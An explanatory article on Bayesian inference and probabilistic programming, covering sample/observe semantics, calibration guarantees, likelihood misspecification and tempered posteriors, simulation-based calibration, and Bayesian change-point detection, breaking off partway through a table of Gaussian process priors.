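# Bayesian methods and probabilistic programming as a route to calibrated, robust AI

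## What Bayesian inference and probabilistic programs are

Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief when data arrive. It starts with probabilities over a set of hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to update them. Probabilistic programming automates this method. A person writes a program that describes how the data could have come about, with a random choice wherever something is unknown, and general-purpose software infers which random choices probably produced the actual data. Epidemiologists, astronomers and drug companies already use such software for ordinary statistics. Some AI researchers want to build AI systems on it, hoping that people can trust the probabilities these systems state.

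*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) divides machine learning roughly into two camps, deep learning and probabilistic machine learning. Deep learning, by far the larger, mainly uses optimisation to adjust the numbers inside a large neural network until its outputs fit the training examples, and it usually ends with a single value for each number. Probabilistic machine learning mainly uses inference, which gives a distribution over all the values that remain plausible. A good deal of work draws on both.

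### Bayes' rule and the forecast that follows from it

Write θ for whatever is unknown and D for the data. Bayes' rule is then

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

where the upright bar means "given". The term p(θ) is the prior, the probability of each value of θ before anyone sees the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a value of θ gives to the data that came. Their product, rescaled so that it adds up to one, is the posterior p(θ | D). The rescaling constant p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the whole model gives to the data, averaged over the prior:

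p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Most users want a forecast more than they want θ itself. If the next observation y depends on the old data only through θ, its forecast is

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the forecasts made under every possible value of θ, weighted by the posterior.

A small example uses both formulas. A doctor gives a new treatment to four patients and three recover. Let θ be the treatment's true recovery rate, and suppose that before the trial she considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible. This flat prior is Beta(1,1), a member of the Beta family of curves. On the interval from 0 to 1, the curve Beta(a,b) has height proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Three recoveries and one failure have likelihood θ³(1−θ), and multiplying this by the prior gives another Beta curve, Beta(4,2).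 In general, each success adds one to a and each failure adds one to b.

For a single further patient, the posterior predictive probability of recovery is the mean of that curve, 4/6, or 0.67. This is lower than the trial's raw frequency of 0.75 because four patients provide little evidence. Recovery rates well below 0.75 could easily have produced three recoveries out of four, and the mean takes those rates into account. Had 300 out of 400 patients recovered, the posterior would be Beta(301,101) and the forecast 0.749, almost equal to the frequency. The posterior can also be used to calculate probabilities that a single estimate can't provide, such as the probability that the treatment helps more than half of all patients, which is 0.81 under Beta(4,2).

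This example is unusually easy because the prior and likelihood combine to give a simple formula for the integral in p(D). Usually no such formula exists. Van de Meent and colleagues explain that Bayesian inference is difficult because the integral runs over every possible setting of the unknowns. One of their examples is a Captcha, the picture of distorted letters that a website shows to keep out bots. If the hidden string has six characters drawn from 62 letters and digits, the sum covers about 57 billion strings, even without considering fonts or smudges.

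### Sample, observe and the running score

A probabilistic program expresses a prior and a likelihood as code. The program below, in Python-like notation, simplifies an example from the same textbook. It estimates the slope of a line through the origin from five noisy points near that line.

```
data = [(1, 2.1), (2, 3.9), (3, 5.3), (4, 7.7), (5, 10.2)]
def model():
    slope = sample(Normal(0, 10))
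    for x, y in data:
        observe(Normal(slope * x, 1), y)
    return slope
```

This program differs from ordinary code in its use of `sample` and `observe`. `sample` draws a value for an unknown quantity from its prior, here a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. `observe` takes a distribution and a value known from the data, and so supplies the likelihood. Here, if the slope is right, each y should equal slope × x, give or take about 1.

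One can think of `observe` as a filter. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) illustrates this with the condition x + y = 8. If x and y are two dice, one can roll both many times and discard every run in which the sum is not 8. The remaining values of x follow the posterior. This method, called rejection sampling, wastes 31 of every 36 runs on average. A more efficient method rolls only x and multiplies the run's weight by the probability that the other die shows 8 − x, which is 1/6 when x is between 2 and 6 and zero when x is 1. Every run then returns a weighted value. With continuous data such as the five points, weighting is necessary because practically no run would hit 2.1 exactly. The weight then uses the height of the bell curve at the observed value.

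Software keeps this weight as a running score, on a logarithmic scale so that multiplication becomes addition. The score starts at 0. Suppose that `sample` draws a slope of 2. The first data point is 2.1 where the line predicts 2, which brings the score to −0.92. The second point brings it to −1.85, and the third, which lies further from the line, brings it to −3.01. After all five points the score is −4.9. A run that draws a slope of 1 ends at −30.0. Because the scale is logarithmic, this gap of 25 means the run with slope 2 counts about 80 billion times as much. The weighted average of the slopes over many runs approaches the posterior mean. For this model, the result can be checked against the exact posterior, which is a bell curve centred on 1.96 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

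The six lines define only the model, and a separate piece of software does the inference. Van de Meent and colleagues describe this as an exchange of messages between the running program and a controller. The program pauses at each `sample` and each `observe` and sends a message. For the weighting method just described, the controller replies to a `sample` message with a random draw from the prior, and to an `observe` message by adding to the score and letting the program continue. A different algorithm could choose the values differently, split one run into several copies, or stop an unpromising run early, all without changing the model. The program and the controller can be written in different languages and run on different machines.

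A second example solves one model with two algorithms. Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* considers a poll of 100 voters that splits 51 to 49 and asks how likely the leader is to win. The program draws the true vote share uniformly between 0 and 1, simulates 100 voters, and returns the poll result and whether the share exceeds one half. Rejection sampling over millions of runs gives a probability of 0.58. The Beta recipe gives the same answer, since the posterior is Beta(52,50) and 58% of its area lies above one half.

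The separation matters because statisticians rarely get a model right the first time. According to van de Meent and colleagues, before such tools existed, most of the effort in a Bayesian analysis went into revising the model, and each revision could mean writing a new inference algorithm by hand. They compare the change to deep learning, where researchers began to explore far more quickly once software automated the tedious calculus of training. The comparison holds only if general inference algorithms work well enough, which is a separate question.

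### What programs can express that fixed graphs cannot

Before probabilistic programs, the standard way to write down a large probability model was the Bayesian network, a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A well-known small example has three nodes, for a burglary, an earthquake and a house alarm that either may set off. Each variable is true or false, so there are eight possible worlds, and the network assigns a probability to each. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell points out a limitation of these networks, which is that somebody has to fix the list of variables in advance. We seldom know in advance which objects exist. A radar operator, for example, sees blips and has to infer how many aircraft there are, if any.

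Programs lift the restriction because they can make random choices about what exists. In Russell's version of the alarm story, there are between one and three earthquake regions, each with zero to four houses, and the model draws those numbers before it draws anything about burglaries. This raises the number of possible worlds from eight to 317,680,374. NET-VISA, a system for monitoring the nuclear test ban treaty, applies the same method to a larger, practical problem. It treats the number of seismic events on Earth as unknown and infers the events from detections at a network of stations, about 90% of which are false alarms. Russell reports that in 2009 the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of events between magnitude 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%. These results are good evidence for the model but weaker evidence for automatic inference, because NET-VISA needed an inference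 algorithm written specially for it.

Programs also gain expressive power from recursion, in which a function calls itself. A program of two or three lines can toss a coin until it lands heads and return the number of tosses, but no finite diagram can represent it because the number of tosses has no upper limit. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, give a more familiar example: a function for a person's eye colour that usually calls itself on the mother or the father, and so goes back through as many generations as necessary. They propose that programs of this kind can express any probabilistic model that a computer can run. They call this a thesis because "any reasonable model" has no formal definition, but they do state a theorem for distributions whose probabilities a computer can calculate digit by digit.

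A probabilistic program can also contain an existing simulator. To read a Captcha this way, one writes code that draws a random string and renders it as a distorted image, then conditions the program on the real image. The posterior is a distribution over strings. In one image in van de Meent and colleagues' textbook, noise makes it nearly impossible to tell whether the fourth character is a B or an R, and the posterior splits between the two. The textbook also mentions plans to treat the Large Hadron Collider's physics simulators in the same way. This approach is attractive because engineers and scientists have already done the hard modelling work in many simulators that run from causes to effects.

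A language model can serve as the distribution that `sample` draws from. Staton reproduces an example in which a program continues the phrase "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. Blocking each forbidden word fragment as it comes up leads to dead ends, such as a sentence that breaks off partway through "mortgage". Conditioning on the rule shifts probability towards openings that can be completed within the five-letter limit.

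### The languages, from BUGS to Gen

Probabilistic programming began in statistics. BUGS, which came out of the Medical Research Council's biostatistics unit in Cambridge in the 1990s, let users specify a model and did the sampling for them. Like a Bayesian network, a BUGS model had a fixed set of variables. Around 2000, computer scientists began to build languages without that limit. Russell names Avi Pfeffer's IBAL as the first significant probabilistic programming language in the full sense. BLOG, from Russell's own group, followed in 2005 and was designed to handle unknown objects. Church, which extended a dialect of Lisp, appeared in 2008 and became popular with cognitive scientists, who used it to model how people reason from limited evidence.

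Since then most of the effort has gone into inference. According to Goodman and colleagues, Stan brought Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to probabilistic programming, a sampling method that uses the slope of the posterior to move through it efficiently. Pyro trains neural networks to approximate the posterior. Venture and Gen let the user program the inference as well as the model, which gives up some automation because one algorithm will not suit every problem.

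Stan and the Python library PyMC are the most widely used probabilistic programming tools today. Both are actively developed, with new releases in September and November 2026. Stan is used in social science, pharmaceutical statistics and market research. Researchers have used PyMC, for example, to estimate how well government measures worked against COVID-19. Pyro is used to combine probabilistic models with deep learning, and Gen has been used in computer vision and robotics. Much of this work is conventional data analysis on models with a fixed list of unknowns, which is far from a general AI system that reasons by Bayes' rule.

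### Calibration, two kinds of uncertainty, and distribution shift

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it predicts happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a system that examines photographs of the retina for disease. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the retinas to which it gives an 80% chance of disease are diseased. The probabilities matter even when the classification stays the same. A doctor would treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease quite differently from one with a 0.1% chance, but a system that only sorts images into "healthy" and "diseased" would label both "healthy".

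Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain. In the treatment example, uncertainty about the recovery rate θ is epistemic. The standard deviation of its posterior falls from 0.18 after four patients to 0.02 after four hundred. Whether the next patient recovers is partly aleatoric. Even if the doctor knew that the rate was 0.75, she could not tell whether this patient would recover. A single probability does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both get a forecast of 0.5, but more tosses would be worthwhile only for the second.

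Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then driven in a Boston winter, where it encounters snow for the first time. Engineers can prepare for snow if they foresee it, but most shifts are harder to handle because nobody foresees them. A system that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay well calibrated after a shift.

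The case for Bayesian AI rests on three hopes. Forecasts that average over all the hypotheses that are still plausible should be calibrated. A model that assigns a probability to its data should make it possible to detect when the data have changed. A prior that encodes the structure of a problem should allow learning from few examples. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed safety designs that depend on probabilistic beliefs of this kind. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In 2014 Russell judged that general-purpose inference for languages like BLOG "remains too slow" for most real applications. Rudner and Toner write that exact Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible for modern neural networks, and that the approximations researchers use instead lose the guarantee that uncertainty estimates will be accurate.

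## When a Bayesian model's probabilities are calibrated

A Bayesian model's probabilities are calibrated when the unknown θ is drawn from the prior, the data are drawn from the likelihood at that θ, and the inference is exact. Events that receive posterior probability q then happen with frequency q. In practice, most of the difficulty is in meeting these conditions.

### The guarantee and its proof

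Let A be a statement about θ or about future data, for example "the treatment helps more than half of all patients". Write q(D) for its posterior probability after data D. Now collect all the data sets for which q(D) equals some number q, say 0.8. The probability that one of these data sets turns up and A is true is

P(A and q(D) = q) = Σ p(D) × P(A | D) = q × Σ p(D) = q × P(q(D) = q)

where both sums run over the data sets in the collection. Dividing by P(q(D) = q) gives P(A | q(D) = q) = q, which is calibration. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

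The conditions are needed because P(A | D) has two meanings here. In the first sum, it is the share of cases with data D in which A is true. In the next step, it is the probability the software computed. These are equal only if the prior and likelihood describe how the cases arise and the software made no error.

The treatment trial from the previous section shows what the theorem covers. If a thousand hospitals each tested a different drug on four patients, and the drugs' recovery rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 200 hospitals would see exactly three recoveries. Each of those hospitals would compute a probability of 0.81 that its drug helps more than half of all patients, and this would be true of about 162 of the 200 drugs.

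This calibration is not guaranteed for one fixed drug. If the drug's true recovery rate is 0.4, about 15% of four-patient trials will still show three recoveries, and after each of those trials the model assigns probability 0.81 to the false claim that the rate exceeds 0.5. The coverage of the central 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% of the posterior on each side, also depends on the true rate. The interval always contains a true rate of 0.5 but never contains one of 0.003, because its lower end is 0.005 even when none of the four patients recovers. The 95% is the average coverage over the prior.

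The guarantee's value therefore depends on where the prior came from. A company that has tested hundreds of drugs can estimate how recovery rates vary among them, and the theorem then describes real frequencies. For a question that comes up once, the prior is a degree of belief, and the theorem shows only that the doctor should expect herself to be calibrated.

The prior matters less as data accumulates. If the likelihood is correct and the model is reasonably well behaved, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the true parameter, and its 95% intervals contain that fixed value in about 95% of repeated experiments. But Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data generally does not repair a wrong likelihood.

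### What a wrong likelihood does

A model is misspecified if no value of θ matches the process that produced the data. The posterior still has to settle somewhere, and under fairly general conditions it settles on the θ whose distribution p_θ is closest to the true distribution g in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(g ‖ p_θ) = ∫ g(y) log [ g(y) / p_θ(y) ] dy

This is the average log score per observation that a forecaster loses by using p_θ instead of the true distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest loss because the log likelihood is a sum over observations. If one parameter value's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, its likelihood is higher by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations, and by about 10^43 after 10,000. This factor depends only on the difference between the two losses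 and the number of observations, so the posterior becomes just as certain when even the best parameter value is badly wrong.

For example, suppose a thermometer in a room at 20 degrees gives 10,000 readings, 100 of which a fault has changed to 1,000 degrees. A model that assumes bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 estimates the temperature as 29.8, the average of all the readings, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.02. Four times as much data with the same share of faults would halve the interval around the same wrong value. Jewson traces this sensitivity to the log score, which has no lower limit. A reading that is nearly impossible under the model lowers the score so much that the whole posterior shifts to accommodate it. The traditional remedy is a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, which gives extreme readings a higher probability.

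Sometimes a posterior is centered on the right value and only its width is wrong. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts, and its variance equals its mean, but real counts often vary more than that. Suppose a hospital's daily admissions have mean 10 and variance 50, and an analyst fits a Poisson model to 100 days of data with a weak prior.

- The posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of √(10/100) = 0.32, so the 95% interval is the sample average plus or minus 0.62.
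- The sample average really varies from one set of 100 days to another with a standard deviation of √(50/100) = 0.71.
- The interval therefore reaches only 0.88 real standard deviations to each side, and it contains the true mean 62% of the time.

With 10,000 days, the interval is ten times narrower, but the sample average also varies ten times less, so coverage is still 62%. The model's forecasts are overconfident too. The fitted model gives a new day about a 97% probability of having between 4 and 17 admissions. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts with extra variation, only 70% of days fall in that range.

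A general formula lies behind this example. With one parameter and n observations,

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nH), real variance of the estimate ≈ J / (nH²)

where H is the average curvature of the log likelihood at the closest parameter value and J is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. In a correct model J equals H and the two variances agree. In the admissions example H is 0.1 and J is 0.5, which gives 10/n and 50/n. Since J can be any multiple of H, Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that real coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level.

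Simulations agree with the formula. In *Bayesian inference for generalized linear models via quasi-posteriors*, Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2023) generated 100 data sets of 1,000 counts each, with a variance 3.5 times the mean, and fitted a Poisson regression to each data set. The formula predicts that 95% intervals will cover the truth about 70% of the time. Actual coverage for the four regression coefficients was between 70% and 75%.

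### Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment

The posterior can also fail to settle on the closest parameter value, at least for a very long time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed this with ordinary linear regression. In the paper's simplest experiment, a coin toss decides each data point. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all assuming noise of constant size. The flat line y = 0 is the true relationship, the simplest candidate and the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and about half the points lie exactly on it. Yet after 100 points the Bayesian average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. The same method did very well when given only the noisy points, for which the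 model is correct.

In their main experiments, y depended weakly on four inputs out of 50 or 100 candidates, and half the points were again exact zeros. Standard Bayesian inference included too many inputs, predicted poorly, and underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 candidates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that it would never recover with an unlimited supply of candidates. Their evidence is experimental, whereas Grünwald and Langford proved such a failure mathematically, but for a more artificial classification problem.

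This happens because a Bayesian forecast averages over many θ, and the average can have properties that no single θ has. Every candidate model has noise of constant size, but the true noise varies with x. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, plotted the variance of the averaged forecast in a similar experiment and found it small near the data points and large elsewhere. Wiggly curves that agree near the data and disagree in between produce this pattern. The average gets a better log score than the flat line, and Bayes' rule favors better log scores, but the average estimates y itself poorly.

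Their repair gives the data less weight. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^η × p(θ)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. With η = 1/5, five observations count as one. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each value on a grid from 1 down to 1/256, it goes through the data in order, using the earlier points to forecast the next one. It then picks the η with the best total score. SafeBayes scores each θ separately and averages the scores, so disagreement among the curves makes the score worse. Scoring the averaged forecast would again reward disagreement, and in their experiments it selected values close to 1.

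In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and removed most of the damage. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference. When half the points were uninformative zeros, it needed about twice as many points, as expected of a good method.

The researchers describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data cause the same trouble. De Heide and colleagues found two real data sets on which standard Bayesian regression did much worse than the tempered version. The failure can therefore occur with real data, though two data sets are too few to show how common it is. They also proved that, for a broad family of regression models, a small enough η satisfies a known condition for settling near the best parameter value, provided that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare.

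### How far tempering helps

The right power is easy to find in the admissions example, where setting η = 1/5 multiplies the posterior variance by five and restores 95% coverage of the mean. Agnoletto and colleagues choose the power automatically by estimating from the residuals how much more the counts vary than they would under a Poisson model. In their simulation, this raised the coverage of 95% intervals to between 95% and 97%.

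A single power η cannot correct the intervals for several parameters when they are wrong by different amounts. In another of their simulations, the noise depended on the inputs while the model assumed it was constant. The 95% intervals covered one coefficient 95% of the time and another only 71%. Any η small enough to correct the second interval would make the first too wide. Jewson describes methods that adjust the shape of the posterior as well as its overall width, so that its variance matches the real variance for every parameter.

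Choosing η is also hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. Wu and Martin compared four selection methods. In a simple test, where the model assumed too little noise, SafeBayes lost coverage as that error grew. The best method overall tuned η on resampled copies of the data until the intervals reached their stated coverage. A harder test used a logistic regression of the wrong shape to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients say they feel better. All four methods failed once the misspecification was serious. Wu and Martin got better results by abandoning the likelihood and building a posterior directly from the number of patients that each threshold misclassifies, with η again tuned for coverage.

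Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, studied how the chosen η changes as data accumulate. In simulated regressions, the η chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant. When η was chosen by the log score on left-out points, it shrank towards zero roughly as 1/n in a misspecified model. At that rate the prior never loses its influence, and the usual large-sample theory no longer applies.

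The most serious limitation is that changing η hardly changes the predictions once the posterior is concentrated, as McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. In the admissions example, with 100 days of data, the standard forecast for a new day has variance 10.1, and tempering with η = 1/5 raises it only to 10.5, while real admissions have variance 50. Tempering widens the uncertainty about the mean, but the forecast is wrong because the model assumes a Poisson distribution whatever the value of θ. Tempering can still improve predictions in small samples. The theorem's assumptions do not hold for Bayesian neural networks, which have a separate puzzle called the cold posterior effect.

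For AI systems, this matters more than interval coverage because users mostly rely on a system's predictions. Calibrating those predictions requires changing the model or correcting its outputs afterwards, as conformal prediction does.

### Measuring calibration

For classifiers the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and computes

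ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions. It is about 90% confident in 600 of them and gets 480 right, which is 80%. It is about 60% confident in the other 400 and gets 240 right, which is exactly 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Predictions can have a low ECE and still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has an ECE of zero. Errors can also cancel within a group of predictions that have similar confidence. If a system reports 80% confidence for every patient and is right for all the men and 60% of the women, it looks perfectly calibrated when there are equal numbers of each. ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped by confidence.

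The log score avoids the first problem because it rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. The forecaster who always says 30% scores −0.61 per day on average. Suppose a better forecaster can tell that half the days have a 50% chance of rain and the other half 10%. Both are calibrated, but the better one scores −0.51. No forecast can beat the true probabilities on average, and the expected shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. However, the score mixes calibration with knowledge. You cannot tell from a score of −0.51 alone whether a forecaster is overconfident or the weather is just hard to predict, so the log score is most useful for comparing forecasters on the same data. The method with the better log score can also make worse point predictions, as happened in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment.

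### Checking the model and the computation

Overconfidence can come from a model that does not fit the data or from software that computes the wrong posterior. Each problem needs its own check, because either can occur without the other.

A posterior predictive check is a way to detect a poor fit. The analyst draws a θ from the posterior, simulates a data set as large as the real one, and computes a summary of it, such as the largest value. After repeating this many times, the analyst looks at where the real data's summary falls among the simulated ones. In the admissions example, simulated sets of 100 days mostly have variances between 7 and 13, but the real variance is about 50, so the model fails the check. In a long enough record, the number of days without admissions would also reveal the poor fit, because a Poisson distribution with mean 10 produces such a day once in 22,000 days, and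 the negative binomial once in 56.

If the analyst had compared only the means, the model would have passed, because both means are about 10. A check can find only faults that affect the chosen summary. It also passes models too easily, because it tests them on the same data they were fitted to. It does not always help in setting η, either. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in linear models with bell-curve noise of known size, the p-value from one such check is the same for every η.

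Simulation-based calibration tests the computation, and it does so by turning the guarantee from the start of this section into an experiment. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give these steps:

1. Draw a "true" θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the likelihood at that θ.
3. Run the inference software on the data to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
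4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true θ. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Given the data, the true θ and the 99 draws all come from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to take any place in the order. The shape of the histogram helps diagnose faults. A U shape means the computed posteriors are too narrow, because the true value too often falls below or above all the draws. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted to one side.

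The repetition is essential, although it means the software has to fit the model hundreds or thousands of times. Talts and colleagues explain why it proves little to pick one true value, simulate data once, and see whether the posterior recovers it, which is a common shortcut. Correct software will sometimes miss the value because the data were unusual, while faulty software that produces a far too wide posterior will include it.

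Simulation-based calibration does not use the real data, so it cannot show whether the model fits them. The Poisson model of admissions would pass. The test can also miss faulty inference software. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior still produces a flat histogram, because the true θ is also a draw from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) fixes this by ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood of the simulated data under each draw. The true θ usually gives its own data a higher likelihood than draws from the prior do, so the ranks cluster at one end. With suitable quantities of this kind, the method can in principle detect any mismatch between the simulator and the inference program.

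*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faulty programs such checks catch. It used 200 test cases designed with programs written by language models in mind, each pairing a correct program with a faulty one that ran without errors. Posterior predictive checks, simulation-based calibration and standard sampler diagnostics together flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 2% of the correct ones. Adding a comparison of log scores on held-out data against a small library of standard models raised detection to 78%. Comparing with the correct program itself, which a real analyst would not have, raised it to 88%. The held-out log score was the most useful single component. Even with the correct program for comparison, the checks caught only 26% of the cases with a wrong link function (the formula that turns a regression's output into a mean or a probability),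 because these programs often still reproduced the data's average and spread.

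## How a Bayesian model can notice that the data have changed

When new cases stop arising in the way the prior and likelihood describe, the calibration guarantee no longer holds and users need a warning. A Bayesian model can warn them through growing uncertainty about its parameters, a low probability for the new input, or a run of outcomes it had forecast as unlikely.

The warning that appears depends on whether the change is in the distribution of inputs, p(x), or in the distribution of outcomes for a given input, p(y | x). Snow changes p(x) for a self-driving car trained in San Francisco. If bacteria become resistant to a hospital's usual antibiotic, p(y | x) changes even though the patients look just like last year's.

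### Uncertainty about the parameters

In linear regression this warning has an exact formula. Suppose that y = wᵀφ(x) + noise, where φ(x) is a list of features computed from the input, w is a list of unknown weights, and the noise has variance σ². If the posterior for w has covariance matrix Σ, the forecast for y at a new input x has variance

σ² + φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

The noise variance σ² is aleatoric. The other term is epistemic and measures how much the predictions at x vary across the weights that are still plausible.

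The simplest case is y = wx, with a standard normal prior on w, noise of variance 1, and ten observations, all at x = 1. The prior and each observation add 1 to the precision of w (one divided by its variance), so its posterior variance is 1/11. At x = 1 the forecast has variance 1 + 1/11 ≈ 1.09. At x = 10 an error in w changes the forecast ten times as much, so the variance of w is multiplied by 100 and the forecast has variance 1 + 100/11 ≈ 10.09. The model is much less certain at an input far from its data, and nobody had to program a special rule for that.

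For a classifier, researchers usually split entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and a fifty-fifty forecast has an entropy of one bit. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate forecasts, and the epistemic part is the difference. Suppose two plausible networks each give a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. The total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives a 100% chance of a cat and the other a 100% chance of a dog, the averaged forecast is still fifty-fifty, but the whole bit is epistemic, which suggests that the networks lacked relevant training data.

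### The probability of the input

A regression model or a classifier describes y given x and assigns no probability to x. Judging whether an input is unusual requires a generative model, which learns the distribution p(x) of the inputs. The user can set a threshold, such as the value of p(x) that 99% of the training inputs exceed, and refuse to rely on forecasts for inputs below it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

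Some probabilistic programs already supply this number. The Captcha program from the first section simulates whole images, so its marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to an image. A photograph of a dog should get a very low probability, because no string of distorted letters could plausibly have produced it.

### A run of improbable outcomes

Parameter uncertainty and input probability do not reveal a change in how familiar inputs relate to outcomes. In the regression formula, Σ depends on the training inputs but not on their outcomes. If the true slope flips from 1 to −1 while the inputs stay at x = 1, the forecast variance is still 1.09 and p(x) is unchanged, although almost every forecast is now wrong. Detecting the change requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

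Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, turned the comparison into an inference problem. They assume that observations fall into runs. The parameters are fixed within a run, and each change-point starts a new run with parameters drawn from the prior. They infer the run length r, the number of observations since the last change-point. The hazard H is the probability that a run ends at any given step. It is constant if run lengths follow a geometric distribution, and otherwise it depends on how long the run has lasted.

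The algorithm keeps a weight for every possible run length. When observation x_t arrives, it computes π_r(x_t), the posterior predictive probability of x_t from the last r observations alone, and updates the weights:

P(r_t = r + 1, x_1…x_t) = P(r_{t−1} = r, x_1…x_{t−1}) × π_r(x_t) × (1 − H)

P(r_t = 0, x_1…x_t) = Σ_r P(r_{t−1} = r, x_1…x_{t−1}) × π_r(x_t) × H

The upper line gives the weights for runs that continue. The lower line adds up the probability that a run has just ended, in which case the next observation starts from the prior. Dividing all the weights by their sum gives the posterior over run lengths, and the forecast for the next observation is an average over that posterior.

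The treatment example shows how quickly a model can detect a change. Suppose that 18 of 20 patients have recovered and the doctor is sure the recovery rate was constant throughout. From now on she allows a 1% chance, before each patient, that the rate has changed to a new value she knows nothing about. Then five patients in a row fail to recover. The first failure had probability 3/22, or 0.14, if the rate had not changed, and 0.5 if it had. The probability that the rate has changed therefore rises from 1% to 4% after one failure, and then to 15%, 39%, 68% and 87%. The probability that the next patient will recover falls to 0.23. A model with no change-points would still put it at 0.70, because it averages the five failures with the earlier successes.

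Exact updating gets slower as data accumulate, because each step adds a possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per step roughly proportional to the expected run length. They applied the method to 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, and the inferred change-points matched abrupt shifts between layers of rock. Their other examples were the volatility of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of British coal-mining disasters over 111 years. Each dataset needed a different likelihood, but the run-length part of the algorithm stayed the same. *BLAST* (2025) adapts the algorithm to streams of images.

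The method needs outcomes, which may come late or never. A bank learns only after years whether a borrower repays, and the method can't protect the first few patients who receive a drug that no longer works. The result also depends on the hazard, the assumed chance of a change before each patient. If the doctor had set it at 1 in 1,000, five failures would have raised the probability of a change to only 39%.

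A wrong likelihood causes false alarms. A day with 25 or more admissions comes once in about 21,000 days under the previous section's Poisson model of hospital admissions, but once in 23 days under the negative binomial distribution. A detector built on the Poisson model would therefore keep reporting changes at a hospital where nothing had changed.

### Uncertainty away from the data comes from the prior

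In the regression example, the variance grew with distance because the model assumed a straight line through the origin. Under a different assumption, the variance can shrink with distance, even with the same ten observations. Suppose that y = wφ(x), where the only feature is a bump centred on the data, φ(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2). At x = 1 the feature equals 1 and the forecast variance is again 1.09. At x = 10 the feature is practically zero, so uncertainty about w adds almost nothing and the variance falls to its lowest level, 1.00, even though there are no observations nearby.

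A Gaussian process avoids this failure. It is a prior directly on functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. With the popular RBF kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²), the function has the same prior variance everywhere, and an observation reduces it only within a distance of roughly l. For a function expected to repeat, one can choose a periodic kernel, with which an observation also reduces the variance one period away. The table compares the four priors, with l = 1 for the RBF kernel and a period of 1 for the periodic one.

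| Prior over functions | Forecast variance at x = 1 | Forecast variance at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the origin | 1.09 | 10.09 |
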